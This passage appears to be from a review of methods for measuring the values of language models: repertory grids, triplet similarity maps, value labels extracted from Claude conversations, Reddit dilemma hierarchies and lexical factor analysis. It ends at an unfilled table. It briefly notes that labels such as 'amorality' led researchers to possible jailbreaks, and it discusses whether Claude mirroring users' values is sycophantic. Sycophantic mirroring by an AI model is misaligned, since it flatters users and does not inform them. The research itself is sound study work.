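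Each triad should get a fresh conversation. Baum hid earlier constructs from participants, who might otherwise have avoided repeating themselves or hunted for synonyms. A model that has its earlier answers in context could do the same. But fresh conversations make the rating step harder, because the model no longer has the triad that produced the construct. Karapanos and Martens (2008), in *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique*, report that their human participants often could not recall a construct's context when rating it. The rating prompt should therefore include both ends of the construct and a short explanation of each.

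The order of the three elements also needs shuffling. A model that tends to single out whichever response comes last will still explain its choice in terms of content, and the explanation will look like a construct. Twelve elements form 220 triads, each with six orders, so running every combination once takes 1,320 short conversations, which is far too many for a human interview but practical with a model. The researcher can discard constructs that depend on a particular order.

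Repeating the same triad in the same order is also useful because a model's answers vary from run to run. A construct that comes up in half the runs is a better candidate than one that comes up once, but frequency is weak evidence, since a stock phrase would also come up often.

The raw list will contain many near-synonyms, such as "blunt versus gentle" and "direct versus softened". A labeller model could merge them, but it would use its own sense of which words belong together. Karapanos and Martens criticise researchers who group constructs from different people by wording alone, without checking whether the ratings agree. It makes sense to apply the same check here and merge two constructs only if their meanings are close and they order the elements in nearly the same way.

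Baum's rule was to stop after three triads in a row produced no new constructs. A researcher interviewing a model can require more triads, perhaps 20, and should apply the rule after merging constructs that mean the same thing. Otherwise, new wordings of old constructs could keep the interview going indefinitely.

The two ends of a construct may not be real opposites. Karapanos and Martens give "easy versus powerful" as an example, since a product can be both. Such pairs made up 16% of the constructs in one of their own studies and 39% in a study by other researchers. In a model's value choices, the obvious risk is "honest versus kind". On a single scale, an answer that is both honest and kind has to go somewhere in the middle, with answers that are neither.

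Rating each end separately avoids this and seems worthwhile even for pairs that look like proper opposites. Karapanos and Martens had 14 people rate three product concepts on each end of four pairs separately, including "practical" and "impractical". If the ends were exact opposites, one dimension would have been enough to describe the ratings, but two dimensions fitted significantly better for all four pairs.

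### An invented grid: five responses to one dilemma

Suppose a user writes that her elderly father has had two minor driving accidents and insists nothing is wrong. A model has considered five responses and produced four constructs. The ratings below are invented.

| Response | Keeps it in the family (1) – brings in outsiders (7) | Leaves the decision to him (1) – takes it away (7) | Stops the danger now (1) – lets it continue (7) | Treats him as a capable adult (1) – manages him (7) |
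|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report him to the licensing authority | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Hide the keys and say the car is being repaired | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Tell him the worry and suggest a driving assessment | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ask his doctor to raise it at the next visit | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Say nothing and wait another month | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The constructs about his decision and about treating him as an adult sound different. One concerns who decides, and the other concerns an attitude towards the father. To see whether the model separates them, the researcher computes the correlation between the two columns:

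r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Both columns have a mean of 4. The deviations from the mean are 3, 3, −2, −1 and −3 for the decision construct, and 2, 3, −3, 0 and −2 for the adult construct. The products of the paired deviations add up to 6 + 9 + 6 + 0 + 6 = 27. The squared deviations add up to 32 and 26, so r = 27/√(32 × 26) = 0.94. The model uses the two constructs in nearly the same way, so this grid gives little reason to count them as separate dimensions. By contrast, the correlation between bringing in outsiders and taking the decision away is only 0.18.

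The decision construct also has a correlation of −0.90 with the danger construct. Much of this apparent conflict between the father's freedom and everyone's safety comes from the choice of responses, because none of the five both stops the danger and leaves the decision to him. Suppose the researcher adds a sixth, in which father and daughter agree that he will stop driving today and she will drive him instead, and the model rates it 1 on the decision, danger and adulthood constructs. The correlation between decision and danger weakens to −0.51, while the one between decision and adulthood stays at 0.95.

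With so few elements, high correlations also arise by chance. The correlation between two unrelated sets of five ratings falls outside ±0.88 about one time in twenty. A grid with 15 constructs has 105 pairs, so about five would look this strong even if the ratings were random. With ten elements, the threshold falls to about ±0.63, but about five pairs would still fall outside it by chance. Repeating the ratings does not solve this, because it reduces the noise in each rating without adding elements.

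Fransella and colleagues are more optimistic about single grids. They argue that statistics designed for groups of people can show that one person's pattern of ratings is very unlikely to be random. This is true of larger grids, but even a pattern that is far from random can come mostly from the choice of elements. Some of Kelly's followers reject numerical grids. Winter thinks they go too far and regards the grid as a mixed method, in which the interview supplies the content and the ratings supply the structure.

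For a model, replacing ratings with comparisons may be the most useful repair. Karapanos and Martens recommend asking which of two elements is closer to a given end of a construct, because ratings of single elements shift with the other elements in the set. The researcher can then build each column from many comparisons. Six elements give only 15 pairs per construct, so this takes little compute.

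Fransella and colleagues note that the correlation between two constructs does not show which one is more important to the respondent. This limits what we can learn about evaluative dimensions from even a perfectly measured grid. For example, the model might rate every response consistently on whether it brings in outsiders but never let this affect its advice.

A language model can also produce a contrast on demand. It has read a great deal about how people compare options, so it can offer a sensible difference between almost any three texts, including one that plays no part in its choices. Some simple controls would show how much of this is going on. The researcher could:

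- include triads made of three paraphrases of the same response, and allow the model to answer that there is no important difference;
- give the same triads to a second model that makes different choices, and see whether it names the same constructs;
- ask the model to compare responses on matters where it has no consistent preference.

If the constructs are much the same under all of these conditions, they reflect a shared vocabulary for describing advice and provide little information about the model under study. If they differ, they are worth testing against the model's choices. The model's stated reasons may not match those choices, but that is a separate problem that affects every method that asks for reasons.

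### Similarity judgments and maps

Researchers can avoid invented reasons by using an *odd-one-out* task, in which the respondent sees three items and picks the one that fits least well, without explaining the choice. *VICE* (2022) describes this as choosing the most similar pair, for example among a suit, a flamingo and a car. In an equivalent task, the respondent sees a reference item and picks which of two others is more like it. A computer can use thousands of such answers to build a map that places items close together when the respondent treats them as similar.

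The computer starts by giving every item random coordinates. For each triplet it calculates how likely the map makes the answer that the respondent actually gave, and then moves the items slightly to make the observed answers more likely. It repeats this until the map stops improving. One common formula, the *crowd-kernel* model, gives the probability that the respondent finds item b more similar to item a than item c is:

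P = (μ + d(a,c)²) / (2μ + d(a,b)² + d(a,c)²)

Here d is the distance between two items on the map, and μ is a small constant that keeps the probability from reaching 0 or 1. Suppose μ is 1, b is 1 unit from a, and c is 3 units from a. The respondent should choose b with probability (1 + 9)/(2 + 1 + 9), or 83%. If b is 2 units from a instead, the probability falls to 67%.

A map of this kind fixes distances but not directions. It can be rotated without changing a single prediction, so the horizontal axis has no special meaning, and a researcher who names it is naming an arbitrary line. *Sparse positive similarity embedding* (SPoSE) deals with this by giving each item a list of scores that cannot be negative and pushing most of them towards zero. The probability that the respondent picks i and j as the most similar pair in a triplet with k is

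P(i,j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where xᵢ·xⱼ multiplies the two items' scores on each dimension and adds the results. Two items are similar if they both score high on the same dimensions. A rotation would usually make some scores negative or spread them across many dimensions, so the individual dimensions become easier to interpret. Unlike Kelly's constructs, they have only one end. An item can be more or less "food-related", but a low score does not say what it is instead.

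Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a language model in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They used 30 concepts, half tools and half reptiles or amphibians. Eighteen people made 3,600 judgments about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and GPT-3 judged the same triplets. The researchers fitted three-dimensional maps to 90% of the answers and used them to predict the remaining 10%. The maps correctly predicted 78% of GPT-3's remaining answers and 75% of people's, compared with 50% for guessing.

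Suresh and colleagues also measured similarity through lists of features and ratings of pairs from 1 to 7. For people, the three methods gave similar results, with any two sharing between 72% and 96% of the variation in distances. GPT-3's feature lists and triplets shared 72%, but its pair ratings shared less than half with either. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these figures provide little evidence about current models. But they show that a map can predict held-out answers to one kind of question well and still fail to describe how the model handles another.

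Larger studies followed. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million triplet judgments from models about 1,854 everyday objects and reduced the judgments to 66 dimensions. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and the fitting method as SPoSE. Du and colleagues found that the dimensions were stable and interpretable.

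The ceiling on the accuracy of a map of one model's judgments is how often the model repeats its own answer to the same triplet. A map that predicts 70% of answers is excellent if the model repeats itself 72% of the time, but mediocre if it does so 95% of the time. For predicting people, the ceiling is how often they agree with one another. On odd-one-out questions about the same collection of objects, they agree only about 67.7% of the time, according to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). Guessing would give 33%.

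In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 77 open models. They gave each model 35,000 triplets drawn from 128 objects, one at a time and without asking for reasons. They then fitted a 30-dimensional map for each model, held out 20% of the answers to check the fit, and measured how closely the map matched a human one. Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a close match. General ability was a less reliable predictor. Some open models that scored much lower than GPT-5.4 on a standard reasoning benchmark matched people better than it did.

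The study used 30 dimensions because that number was enough to describe the human map, and it used objects selected to vary in familiarity, artificiality, animacy and size. Both choices make sense for measuring a model's resemblance to people, but they made the study less likely to reveal a distinction that is important to a model and absent from people's judgments.

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity judgments may not obey the rules that distances on any map must obey, and Ku and colleagues raise the same objection for language models. On a map, if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a cannot be very far from c. Yet someone might find a white lie similar to tact, and tact similar to good manners, but a white lie nothing like good manners. Held-out triplets will reveal some of these failures, because no arrangement of the items can predict the answers well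 when the judgments break the rules.

### Using values or dilemmas as items

The mathematics doesn't restrict the method to objects. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words and found that instruction training again predicted a closer match to people. The obvious next step, using value words such as "honesty", "loyalty" and "ambition", would be easy but not very informative because, as with Schwartz's circle, a tidy map might show only that the model knows how people use the words. Ku and colleagues describe how models trained largely on text can even reproduce the human colour wheel.

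Complete responses to dilemmas are better items because they are what the model has to choose between, but they also resemble each other in irrelevant ways. Asked which of three pieces of advice is the odd one out, a model may well pick the only one about money, or the longest. The researcher can reduce this problem by using many responses to the same dilemma and keeping their length and format similar. The resulting map applies only to that dilemma, so the researcher has to map other dilemmas to find out whether the same dimensions appear there.

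The wording of the question is a harder choice. "Which is most similar?" lets the respondent decide what counts, which is the reason for using the method, but it also invites answers about topic and style. "Which two are most alike in how right they are?" directs attention to evaluation but may reduce everything to a single scale from bad to good. A researcher could run both versions and look for dimensions that appear in each. The comparison would also guard against the problem Suresh and colleagues found in GPT-3, where the structure depended on the task.

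The number of judgments needed is modest. Studdiford and colleagues used a rule of thumb that the number of triplets grows as n · d · log₂(n), where n is the number of items and d the number of dimensions. With 128 items and 30 dimensions, this gives about 26,900. A study of 60 responses to one dilemma with five dimensions would need about 1,800 triplets, or 3,600 if each is asked with the options in both orders. Measuring the model's consistency would require further repetitions. Researchers should choose the number of dimensions by adding one at a time until predictions of the model's held-out answers stop improving.

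Someone still has to name the dimensions, and the names can be awkward even when the dimensions describe everyday objects. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions of human similarity judgments, including "animal-related" and "valuable or precious", but also "oriented or many things" and "repetitive or spiky". People would probably disagree more about names for dimensions of moral advice, since "respectful" and "permissive" could easily describe the same group of responses.

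The grid could help here if the model has rated the 60 responses on the constructs it supplied and has separately judged their similarity without giving reasons. The researcher can then check whether any direction on the map predicts the ratings on each construct. If a direction predicts the ratings for "leaves the decision to him versus takes it away", the model also draws that distinction when nobody has mentioned it. A construct with no matching direction may be a contrast that the model can describe but does not otherwise draw, or one that the similarity question failed to bring out.

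A match would not show what the model prefers. A model could separate formal from informal advice in every triplet and have no preference between them. Similarity judgments can show which differences a model detects, but finding out which of them count for or against a response requires data on its choices.

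## Values extracted from conversations and grouped afterwards

Repertory grids and similarity tasks need a researcher to question the model. A company that runs a chatbot also has records of its model's replies to users' own questions. Huang and colleagues used such records to produce their list of 3,307 values. They selected the subjective conversations and had a labeller model name the values in each reply. They then pooled the names, sorted them into groups and named the groups.

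### From a conversation to a list of values

The conversations took place on Claude.ai during one week in February 2025, and 91% of them were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model had picked out the subjective ones, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of its judgments in a sample.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the labelling. Huang and colleagues prompted it to look for places where the assistant endorsed a user's values and helped the user act on them, introduced a new consideration, or implied a value by redirecting a request or framing a choice. In their example, a user complains that they and their role at work are mismatched. A reply that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that suggests using the situation to build new skills expresses "professional growth".

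The labeller recorded users' values only when users stated them outright. It found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users, with no user values in 54.9% of conversations. When the researchers used a different prompt to ask the same labeller how Claude had responded to the user's values, it found values to respond to in 64.3% of conversations, probably because this prompt did not limit it to explicit statements.

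To protect privacy, the tool discarded any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations. A value Claude expressed once, in a very unusual situation, would therefore be missing from the list.

In the researchers' validation, human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8% of the time. This check can catch wrong labels, but it can't show that the chosen vocabulary works better than another would. A reviewer who accepts "encouragement" as the label for an encouraging reply would probably have accepted "warmth", "support" or "optimism" too.

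### Sorting the words

To group the values, the researchers turned each name into an embedding and applied *k-means clustering*, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups by putting each item in the group whose average is closest. A language model drafted the group names. Repeating the process gave 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of everything the labeller found.

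Letting the labeller choose its own words turned up distinctions that human questionnaires tend to leave out. Huang and colleagues found an equivalent for each of Schwartz's values, but few of the human frameworks they examined had anything like "logical coherence". The list also included "dominance" and "amorality", mostly at around 0.01% of conversations. A researcher would be unlikely to put "amorality" on a questionnaire for a helpful assistant, but these two labels led the team to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

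We learn much less about Claude from the five groups, because the clustering algorithm compares only the words on the list. It would have produced the same groups whether Claude expressed "honesty" in every conversation or in a hundred. The list also includes "personal autonomy", "team autonomy", "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy". Comparing these words cannot show whether one general concern leads Claude both to respect a patient's refusal of treatment and to let a student find the answer alone, or whether the two behaviors are unrelated.

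The value "helpfulness" appeared in Claude's replies in 23.4% of conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9%, "transparency" in 17.4%, "clarity" in 16.6% and "thoroughness" in 14.3%. These five account for almost 24% of all the labels. Three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125 of the 308,210.

Claude was presumably trying to be helpful in far more than the 23.4% of conversations where the labeller recorded helpfulness. The labeller gave only about four labels per conversation and seems to have recorded whatever stood out, so a missing label is weak evidence that a value was absent.

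### Variation with the task and the user

Huang and colleagues tested whether a value appears unusually often with a particular task using an *adjusted residual*:

r = (O − E) / √[E(1 − pᵥ)(1 − pₜ)]

O is the number of times the value appears with the task, and E is the number expected if values and tasks were unrelated. The value's share of all labels is pᵥ, and the task's share is pₜ. Suppose there are 100,000 labels, of which 500 are "healthy boundaries" and 2,000 come from conversations about relationships. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 10 labels to be in both groups. If there are 60, r = 50/√(10 × 0.995 × 0.98) = 16. The researchers counted any r above 4.33 as significant. They used this strict threshold because they tested many pairs.

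In the data, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were strongly associated with relationship advice, "historical accuracy" with controversial historical events, and "human agency" with the ethics of technology. Some of these associations may come from the subject matter, since almost any sensible reply about a difficult relationship will mention boundaries.

Residuals are a good way to rule out chance but a poor way to rank associations, and the researchers use them for both. In the invented example, "healthy boundaries" is six times as frequent as expected. If a common value has 10,000 labels and a common task has 20,000, we would expect 2,000 labels to fall under both. If 2,700 do, the residual is 18.4, which is higher than the one for "healthy boundaries", although the common value is only 1.35 times as frequent as expected.

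The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1% of conversations where Claude supported what the user valued, 15.3% where it reframed the user's concern, and 1.2% where it strongly resisted. Claude tended to express "authenticity" when the user did, and "ethical integrity" and "honesty" when the user expressed "deception". Part of this mirroring comes from the prompt, which told the labeller to count a user's value as Claude's when Claude endorsed it. Anthropic says in its post about the study that mirroring can be appropriate or sycophantic, and that these results don't show which it is.

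Claude strongly resisted in only 3.0% of conversations, but these may be the most informative part of the data. Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted or reframed, particularly "intellectual honesty", "harm prevention" and "epistemic humility". Conversations in which Claude doesn't do what the user wants are also the closest this dataset comes to showing that a value changes what Claude does.

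### Four axes from 309,815 conversations

Anthropic's July 2026 study groups values by whether they appear in the same replies rather than by meaning. The sample came from two weeks in May 2026 and was split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each model-language pair.

The labeller could write any value name it liked in 2025, but the 2026 labeller also had a different task: it marked each of the 339 merged values as present or absent in every conversation, making about 105 million judgments. This prevents values from going unmentioned because something else stood out more. But the list came from conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models, so the labeller could not record a value that first appeared in a later model.

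The researchers next controlled for task, topic and user values. A common way to do this is to predict each label from those variables and keep only the difference between the actual label and the prediction. Suppose "encouragement" appears in 70% of conversations in which someone asks for feedback on a business plan. An encouraging reply to such a request then scores +0.3, and one without encouragement scores −0.7. The researchers then compressed the labels into a few axes. Anthropic's post describes this step only as "dimensionality reduction", a family of methods that includes principal component analysis.

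| Axis | Strongest values at one end | Strongest values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | Responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | Rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | Brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
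| Candor vs. execution | Intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimization, action orientation, order |

On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than the average, so a fairly small set of values accounts for most of the axis. The axes also overlap. "Accommodation" and "respect for preferences" belong to both deference and brevity, and "transparency" to both rigor and candor.

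Opus 4.7 leaned the most, by 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 and towards deference and brevity by 0.14 each. Opus 4.6 leaned towards rigor by 0.10, deference by 0.09 and brevity by 0.08.

The gap between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on the deference–caution axis is therefore 0.38 standard deviations. If each model's positions follow a bell curve with about the same spread, a random Opus 4.7 conversation will be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the two models did not differ. Differences between the three models account for only about 3% of the variation on this axis, and the rest is between conversations with the same model.

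Languages differed most on warmth–rigor and candor–execution, and least on the two axes where the models differed most. This is some evidence that the four axes are separate, because if they all measured a single difference, we would expect models and languages to differ most on the same ones. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. It leaned most towards candor in Dutch, where it often admitted its own errors, and most towards execution in Indonesian.

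If the labeller reads Hindi differently from Russian, that alone could produce differences between languages. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels manually and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out a remaining bias. The LessWrong post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* offers some outside support for an effect of language. It gave translated prompts on sensitive topics to two GPT-5.4 models and two Claude 4.6 models, and found that their value judgments still changed with the language. It tested only four languages and a small set of topics, and its author warns against inferring a coherent value system for each language.

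The labeller's descriptions of Claude's behaviour may be the most useful result for designing later experiments. Whenever the labeller marked a value as present, it also wrote a short account of how Claude had expressed it. Opus 4.7 tended to flag risks unprompted and criticise users' work candidly, while Sonnet 4.6 tended to mirror the user's tone and offer comfort without judgment. It is much easier for a researcher to write two replies that differ only in whether they flag a risk than two that differ only in "caution".

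### A hierarchy built from Reddit dilemmas

*Growth First, Care Second?* uses Huang and colleagues' method, but on text written by people. The researchers took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's advice. Each dilemma has two options with their costs and benefits. GPT-4o named the main value motivating each option in one to four words. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, it chose "fulfillment" for moving and "stability" for staying.

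This produced 2,288 values, which the researchers clustered into a hierarchy. They fixed the number of top-level groups at four and the number of levels, including the original list, at four. The number of groups at each level, n_l, then followed from a formula that shrinks the list by the same proportion every time:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (4 / 2,288)^(1/3) ≈ 0.12

The formula gives about 276 groups, then 33, then 4. The published hierarchy has 175, 33 and 4, presumably because the researchers also merged groups with similar names. The four top-level groups are exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

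The researchers checked the work more thoroughly than is usual in this literature. Two of them reviewed 800 of GPT-4o's labels, and both accepted 92%. They also sorted 458 of the 2,288 values into the four top-level groups by hand. They agreed on 423, and the algorithm had put 96.7% of those in the same group, so its grouping matched both of theirs for about 89% of the sample.

These checks show that the words fit the groups, but not that four is the right number of groups, because the reviewers had to choose among those four.

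The four groups closely resemble those in Schwartz's theory, which the researchers take as a sign of coherence. Part of the resemblance could come from the clustering, because this study grouped its value names by their embeddings, and the earlier work on survey questions showed that embeddings can recover Schwartz's dimensions from wording alone. A similar procedure applied to Claude's conversations produced practical and epistemic groups that have no counterpart among Schwartz's four. The hierarchy depends heavily on the input text, and people on Reddit ask about moving house and leaving jobs more often than about debugging code.

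GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each picked one option in every dilemma without giving reasons. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged. The researchers calculated how often each value won against each of the other three and averaged the three rates. For example, if growth won 55% of its contests with security, 50% with achievement and 66% with benevolence, its overall rate would be 57%. In the real data, benevolence and connection had the lowest rate for all three models, and growth ranked significantly above both benevolence and security.

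Choices are better evidence of the values a model uses than labels are. But moving to a city and staying in a small town also differ in rent, distance from family and effort, and a single label has to cover all these differences. The researchers acknowledge that reducing each option to one value is a simplification. If models tend to favour action over staying put, some of that tendency could show up here as a preference for growth. The hierarchy was also built from Reddit and then applied to these three models, so none of the values came from the models' own text, except that GPT-4o supplied the names.

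### The labeller's vocabulary

In all three studies, a language model decided what to call the values or whether they were present. In the study of Claude, the labeller was also a Claude model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find "helpful" behaviour because its training emphasised helpfulness. They also argue that using Claude may make the labels more accurate, since it may better understand the principles behind its own replies.

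Even if that is true of individual labels, there could still be a problem with the axes, because they depend on which labels appear together. Suppose a reply opens with a sentence of praise, and the labeller marks it as "warmth", "positivity", "encouragement" and "positive framing". The data then contain four correlated values for one thing Claude did. If the labeller also tends to associate warm writing with less rigor, it will mark "rigor" less often on such replies, whatever their content. An axis from warmth to rigor would then describe how Sonnet 4.6 associates the words, much as Fred's ratings in the repertory grid manual might only show that he thinks of cold-eyed people as mean.

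The number of near-synonyms on the list also affects which axes rank highest. In principal component analysis, if k labels all have a correlation of ρ with each other and none with anything else, their shared component has an eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, ten labels give 3.7 and three give 1.6. Merging ten words for caution into three would therefore cut the eigenvalue by more than half without any change in Claude's behaviour, and another axis might then rank above it. Some near-synonyms remained after Anthropic's team merged labels. Three of the four strongest values at the caution end are "responsible communication", "responsibility" and "responsible guidance".

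A labeller might also fail to mark its own habits because it treats them as the normal way to answer. Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations as well as those of the two Opus models, so it may have marked unprompted warnings from Opus 4.7 more often than a labeller that gives such warnings itself would.

The obvious test is to have models from other companies label the same conversations and see whether the same four axes appear. *Same Text, Different Numbers* found that scores depended a good deal on which model assigned them, so there is reason to expect some differences. Privacy makes this test difficult with Claude.ai data. Anthropic has been piloting a tool called Anthropic Insights with outside research groups since February 2026, but Claude still reads the conversations and answers the researchers' questions about them, so outsiders can influence the questions but can't replace Claude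 as the labeller. Huang and colleagues also tried their extraction prompts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations where anyone could compare labellers.

### Values expressed together and values traded off

Huang and colleagues justify reading values from replies by appealing to *revealed preference*, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want. A model answering an open question could have written many other things, so its reply is a kind of choice. But an economist learns something from a shopper buying apples because the stall also sold pears, and a transcript doesn't show what else the model could have written.

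This matters most for the two-ended axes. Warmth and rigor could be negatively correlated just because Claude responds warmly to good business plans and rigorously to bad ones, since Anthropic's analysis doesn't control for the quality of the plan. The correlation therefore doesn't show that Claude gives up warmth to gain rigor. Given a choice between two equally rigorous drafts, Claude might always pick the warmer one, or have no preference.

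A situation can also call for one value but not another at the same end of an axis. Honesty and transparency are both at the candor end of their axis because they usually appear together, but a user might ask for an honest opinion of a colleague whose personal details Claude has good reason to keep private. An axis also can't show a value that is present in every reply, even if Claude would never choose a reply without it, just as a comparison between models misses what all of them share.

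Researchers have tried to fill this gap by writing dilemmas around pairs of values. For example, a request in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing".

Depth versus brevity can be an evaluative dimension, even though it sounds like style. If Claude consistently prefers the shorter of two otherwise equal replies, brevity affects its choices, just as honesty might. But length can also distort the labels. A long reply has more room to show nuance and critical thinking, so a labeller will find more of both, and an axis that mostly tracks word count could look like one about intellectual depth. Anthropic's listed controls do not include length.

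### What the controls remove and what the axes leave out

Without controls, the axes would mostly describe what people ask for, with requests for comfort at one end and requests for code review at the other. But controls also remove some behaviour that belongs to Claude. If Claude becomes more cautious whenever the topic is medical, that caution is a regular feature of its judgment, and controlling for topic would hide it.

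Controlling for user values is the hardest case. Suppose Claude tends to adopt whatever the user cares about, praising ambition to ambitious users and caution to cautious ones. That tendency would be important and arguably a form of deference, but controlling for user values removes most of it before the deference axis is calculated. Publishing the axes with and without each control would show how much each control changes them.

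The four axes then capture about 15% of the variation that remains. If 339 equally weighted labels were unrelated, any four axes would capture only 4/339 of the variation, or 1.2%. So 15% reflects real structure in the labels, though not necessarily in Claude. Some of the other 85% must be labelling error, which is bound to be considerable in 105 million yes-or-no judgments about things like "nuance". Labelling a sample of conversations several times would give an estimate of this error. The rest consists of differences that the axes miss, some of which could matter a great deal in particular situations. For example, whether Claude respects a patient's refusal of treatment might barely affect the overall pattern, because so few conversations involve such a refusal.

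### Agreement with how people see the models

Anthropic's main argument for the method is that the models' positions on the axes match their reputations. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution and candor. Users have commented that it hedges more than other models, and Anthropic's staff described it as relatively transparent, honest and humble. Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth, and its launch post described it as warm.

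The Decoder objects that this isn't an independent check, because the results largely match profiles that Anthropic had already described. Blind ratings would be better evidence. People could rate how warm or cautious a reply was without knowing which model wrote it, and the researchers could compare those ratings with the axes.

The match is also less exact than the post suggests. The sample was split equally among the three models, so their average positions on an axis should add up to about zero, as they do on deference–caution and depth–brevity. On warmth–rigor, Sonnet 4.6 is at 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 is at 0.10 towards rigor, so Opus 4.7 should be at about 0.07 towards rigor. That would make Opus 4.6 the most rigorous of the three, but the post describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous, in line with its reputation.

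Even a perfect match between users' impressions and the labels would mainly be evidence that the labels are accurate. If users and Sonnet 4.6, the labeller, both find Opus 4.7 cautious, its replies probably do contain more warnings. But both form that impression from finished replies, and neither has seen Opus 4.7 choose between a reply with a warning and the same reply without one.

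## Value words and factor analysis across many models

Anthropic's four axes come from three closely related models. Other researchers have looked for dimensions across models from many companies, using a method that psychologists developed to study personality.

The method rests on the *lexical hypothesis*, which holds that when a difference between people matters to a community, its language acquires words for it, and the most important differences usually get a single word, such as "generous". If so, psychologists can find the main dimensions of personality by analysing vocabulary. They collect trait words from dictionaries, remove rare and redundant ones, have people rate themselves or others on the rest, and run a factor analysis on the ratings. The Big Five personality traits came out of this work. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) notes that replications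 across languages support an alternative with six factors, so the result isn't completely settled even for people.

It is less clear why the hypothesis should hold for language models, because people coined these words to describe each other. Chatbots differ in important ways that English has no common word for, such as whether they add unrequested warnings to every answer. Contreras avoided this problem by describing such habits in whole sentences. As with Schwartz's circle, a model may also have learned any structure in its vocabulary from human text. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* describes a 2024 study that recovered the Big Five from the probabilities a language model gave to trait adjectives.

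### ValueLex

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, made the first attempt to build a value system for language models this way, using a method they called ValueLex. They gave more than 30 models prompts such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows", varied sampling settings such as temperature, and counted each combination of model and settings as a respondent. The 525 respondents produced 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 distinct value terms.

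A factor analysis of which words occurred together, followed by clustering, gave three dimensions. GPT-4 named them competence (with words like "accuracy" and "efficiency"), character ("empathy", "kindness") and integrity ("fairness", "transparency").

Results differed for models trained only to predict text, which produced 564 distinct words and dimensions resembling Schwartz's four groups. One such model's list of values included family, money, health and faith, while the list from a model trained to follow instructions included confidentiality, competence and objectivity. Training a model to follow instructions may change its values, or it may just teach the model how an assistant is supposed to describe itself.

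Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, criticise ValueLex for relying on self-report and for changing the temperature to create respondents with different values, which they say has little effect. Its word list also contains nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism, three of Schwartz's ten values. Ye and colleagues found all three values in models' advice, which included the belief that art should bring joy, so their absence from the list may not be a real finding about chatbots.

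They also object to using co-occurrence to measure correlation. When they applied it to Schwartz's values, most of the results contradicted his circle. That is weak evidence against the method, since models' values may not follow the circle. The more basic problem is that anyone listing their values avoids repetition. A model that has just written "honesty" is less likely to add "truthfulness", so two words for the same concern could look unrelated.

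### From model text to five factors

Ye and colleagues' own method takes its values from what models write when they are discussing something else. It has six steps:

1. Collect text. The researchers combined models' answers from three datasets, including ValueBench's advice questions and a collection focused on safety, and added the ValueLex word list.
2. Break the text into short statements that reveal a value, such as "Preference for a creative job over a highly structured one".
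3. Name the values behind each statement, using a second model called Kaleido. Together with the ValueLex words, this gave 127,407 labels, 1,183 of them distinct.
4. Filter the names. When two were near-duplicates, the researchers kept the more frequent one, which left 123.
5. Score the subjects. A *subject* is one model under one system prompt, and 33 models with 21 prompts each make 693. Every subject answered 123 advice questions, one written for each value. The researchers then scored all the answers on all the values, using the method that Ye and colleagues had published in 2024.
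6. Run a principal component analysis on the 693 sets of scores. The eigenvalues levelled off at the fifth or sixth component, and the researchers kept five.

They then removed values that loaded unclearly or made a factor less reliable. The full list of loadings contains 92 of the 123 values.

| Factor | Sample loadings | Number of values | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
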